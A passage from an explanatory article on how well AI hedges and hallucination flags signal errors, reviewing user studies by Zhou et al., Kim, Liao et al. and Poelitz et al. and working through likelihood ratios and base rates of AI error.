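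| 4 | 55 | 31 | 56% |

The paper reasonably calls the number of flags a usable signal of confidence, but going from one flag to four multiplied the odds of a true hallucination by only 3.7, and a second flag made no apparent difference. If each extra flag had independently tripled the odds, three extra flags would have multiplied them by 27.

Of the 55 items with four flags, 18 were mistakes by the verifier. Repeating a check can repeat its mistakes, just as a model can give the same wrong answer five times. (These figures don't give likelihood ratios, because the audit left out items with no flags.)

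The remedy is to treat each combination of signals as a separate test result. Two yes/no signals have four combinations, and a graded sample gives a ratio for each. With more signals, some combinations will be too rare to give a reliable ratio, but a logistic regression that includes all the signals can allow for their overlap. Both methods need every signal to be recorded for the same set of answers, so ratios from separate studies aren't enough.

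### What readers do with hedges

These calculations describe what a careful reader should do. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, what people did depended heavily on the exact wording. Only 4% would rely on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I would answer it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Even similar phrases got different results, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although with only 25 people that is a difference of four participants.

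Such a sharp drop can be rational. If looking up the answer is easy, a small rise in the chance of error can push that chance past the threshold at which checking is worthwhile. Someone's choice to rely or check shows only whether they put the chance of error above or below that threshold.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a larger experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes/no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. For some participants, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the AI's answers, so a hedge carried no information about error and both likelihood ratios were about 1.

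First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" still improved people's accuracy, from 63.9% without hedges to 72.8%. Participants agreed with the AI less often and were more likely to search the internet when an answer had a hedge (34% against 23%). Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

Hedges placed at random could help people because the AI was so often wrong. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right. On those figures, random hedges improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, they would slightly lower it. People with no AI got 74.2% right, so the hedges mostly reversed the loss of accuracy caused by a bad assistant.

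When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, participants who saw first-person hedges on other questions got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% for those who never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues didn't test this difference, but if anything it suggests that seeing some hedges made people warier of unhedged answers too.

### Hedges on the right answers and on the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) varied how well an AI's hedges matched its errors. The 210 participants read recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and the AI, GPT-4.1, tried to place it. The AI chose the right piece about 36% of the time. Participants said whether they would accept each move or intervene. One of the five groups could see the board, but the groups compared here could not.

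One group saw the AI's messages with a precise description of the piece it had placed. Another group saw the same messages with hedges added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. These hedges had a false-positive rate of zero, which no real model could match. They cut acceptance of the hedged errors from 59% to 34%, a statistically significant drop. Acceptance of correct moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

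For a third group, the researchers placed hedges according to GPT-4.1's own uncertainty. They asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge themselves when its probabilities were spread widely. Unprompted, all three models in the study gave generic hedges on fewer than 1% of turns. Of the moves with added hedges, 29 were wrong and 13 were correct. Because 64% of moves were wrong overall, the LR+ is only about 1.3.

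| Type of move | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with the model's uncertainty as the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Correct, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The rise from 56% to 62% is not reliable evidence that people trust a plain error more when the AI hedges elsewhere. Poelitz and colleagues report no significant differences in acceptance between these two groups, each of which had only 42 people. In the group with perfectly placed hedges, acceptance of the errors without a hedge fell from 51% to 37%. Together with the results from Kim and colleagues, this leaves little support for the idea that occasional hedges lead people to trust plain answers more.

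The harm from false alarms is a more plausible worry. Acceptance of correct moves with a hedge fell by 38 points, although there were only 13 such moves. Participants seem to have reacted about as strongly to misplaced hedges as to accurate ones, which is unsurprising because they had no way to learn how reliable the hedges were.

The precise descriptions helped as much as the perfect hedges. A group that saw only the AI's original, often vague messages accepted 78% of wrong moves. Adding descriptions cut this to 57%, and adding perfect hedges as well cut it to 36%. Developers can't provide perfect hedges, but they can provide descriptions of what the AI did, which let readers check the move against their own instruction.

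The group with the original messages also badly misjudged the base rate. On average, they gave each move a 78% chance of being correct, when only 36% were, so they underestimated the odds of error by a factor of about 6. A hedge with an LR+ of 2.2 would have corrected less than half of that gap on a log scale, so telling participants how often the AI was wrong would probably have helped them more.
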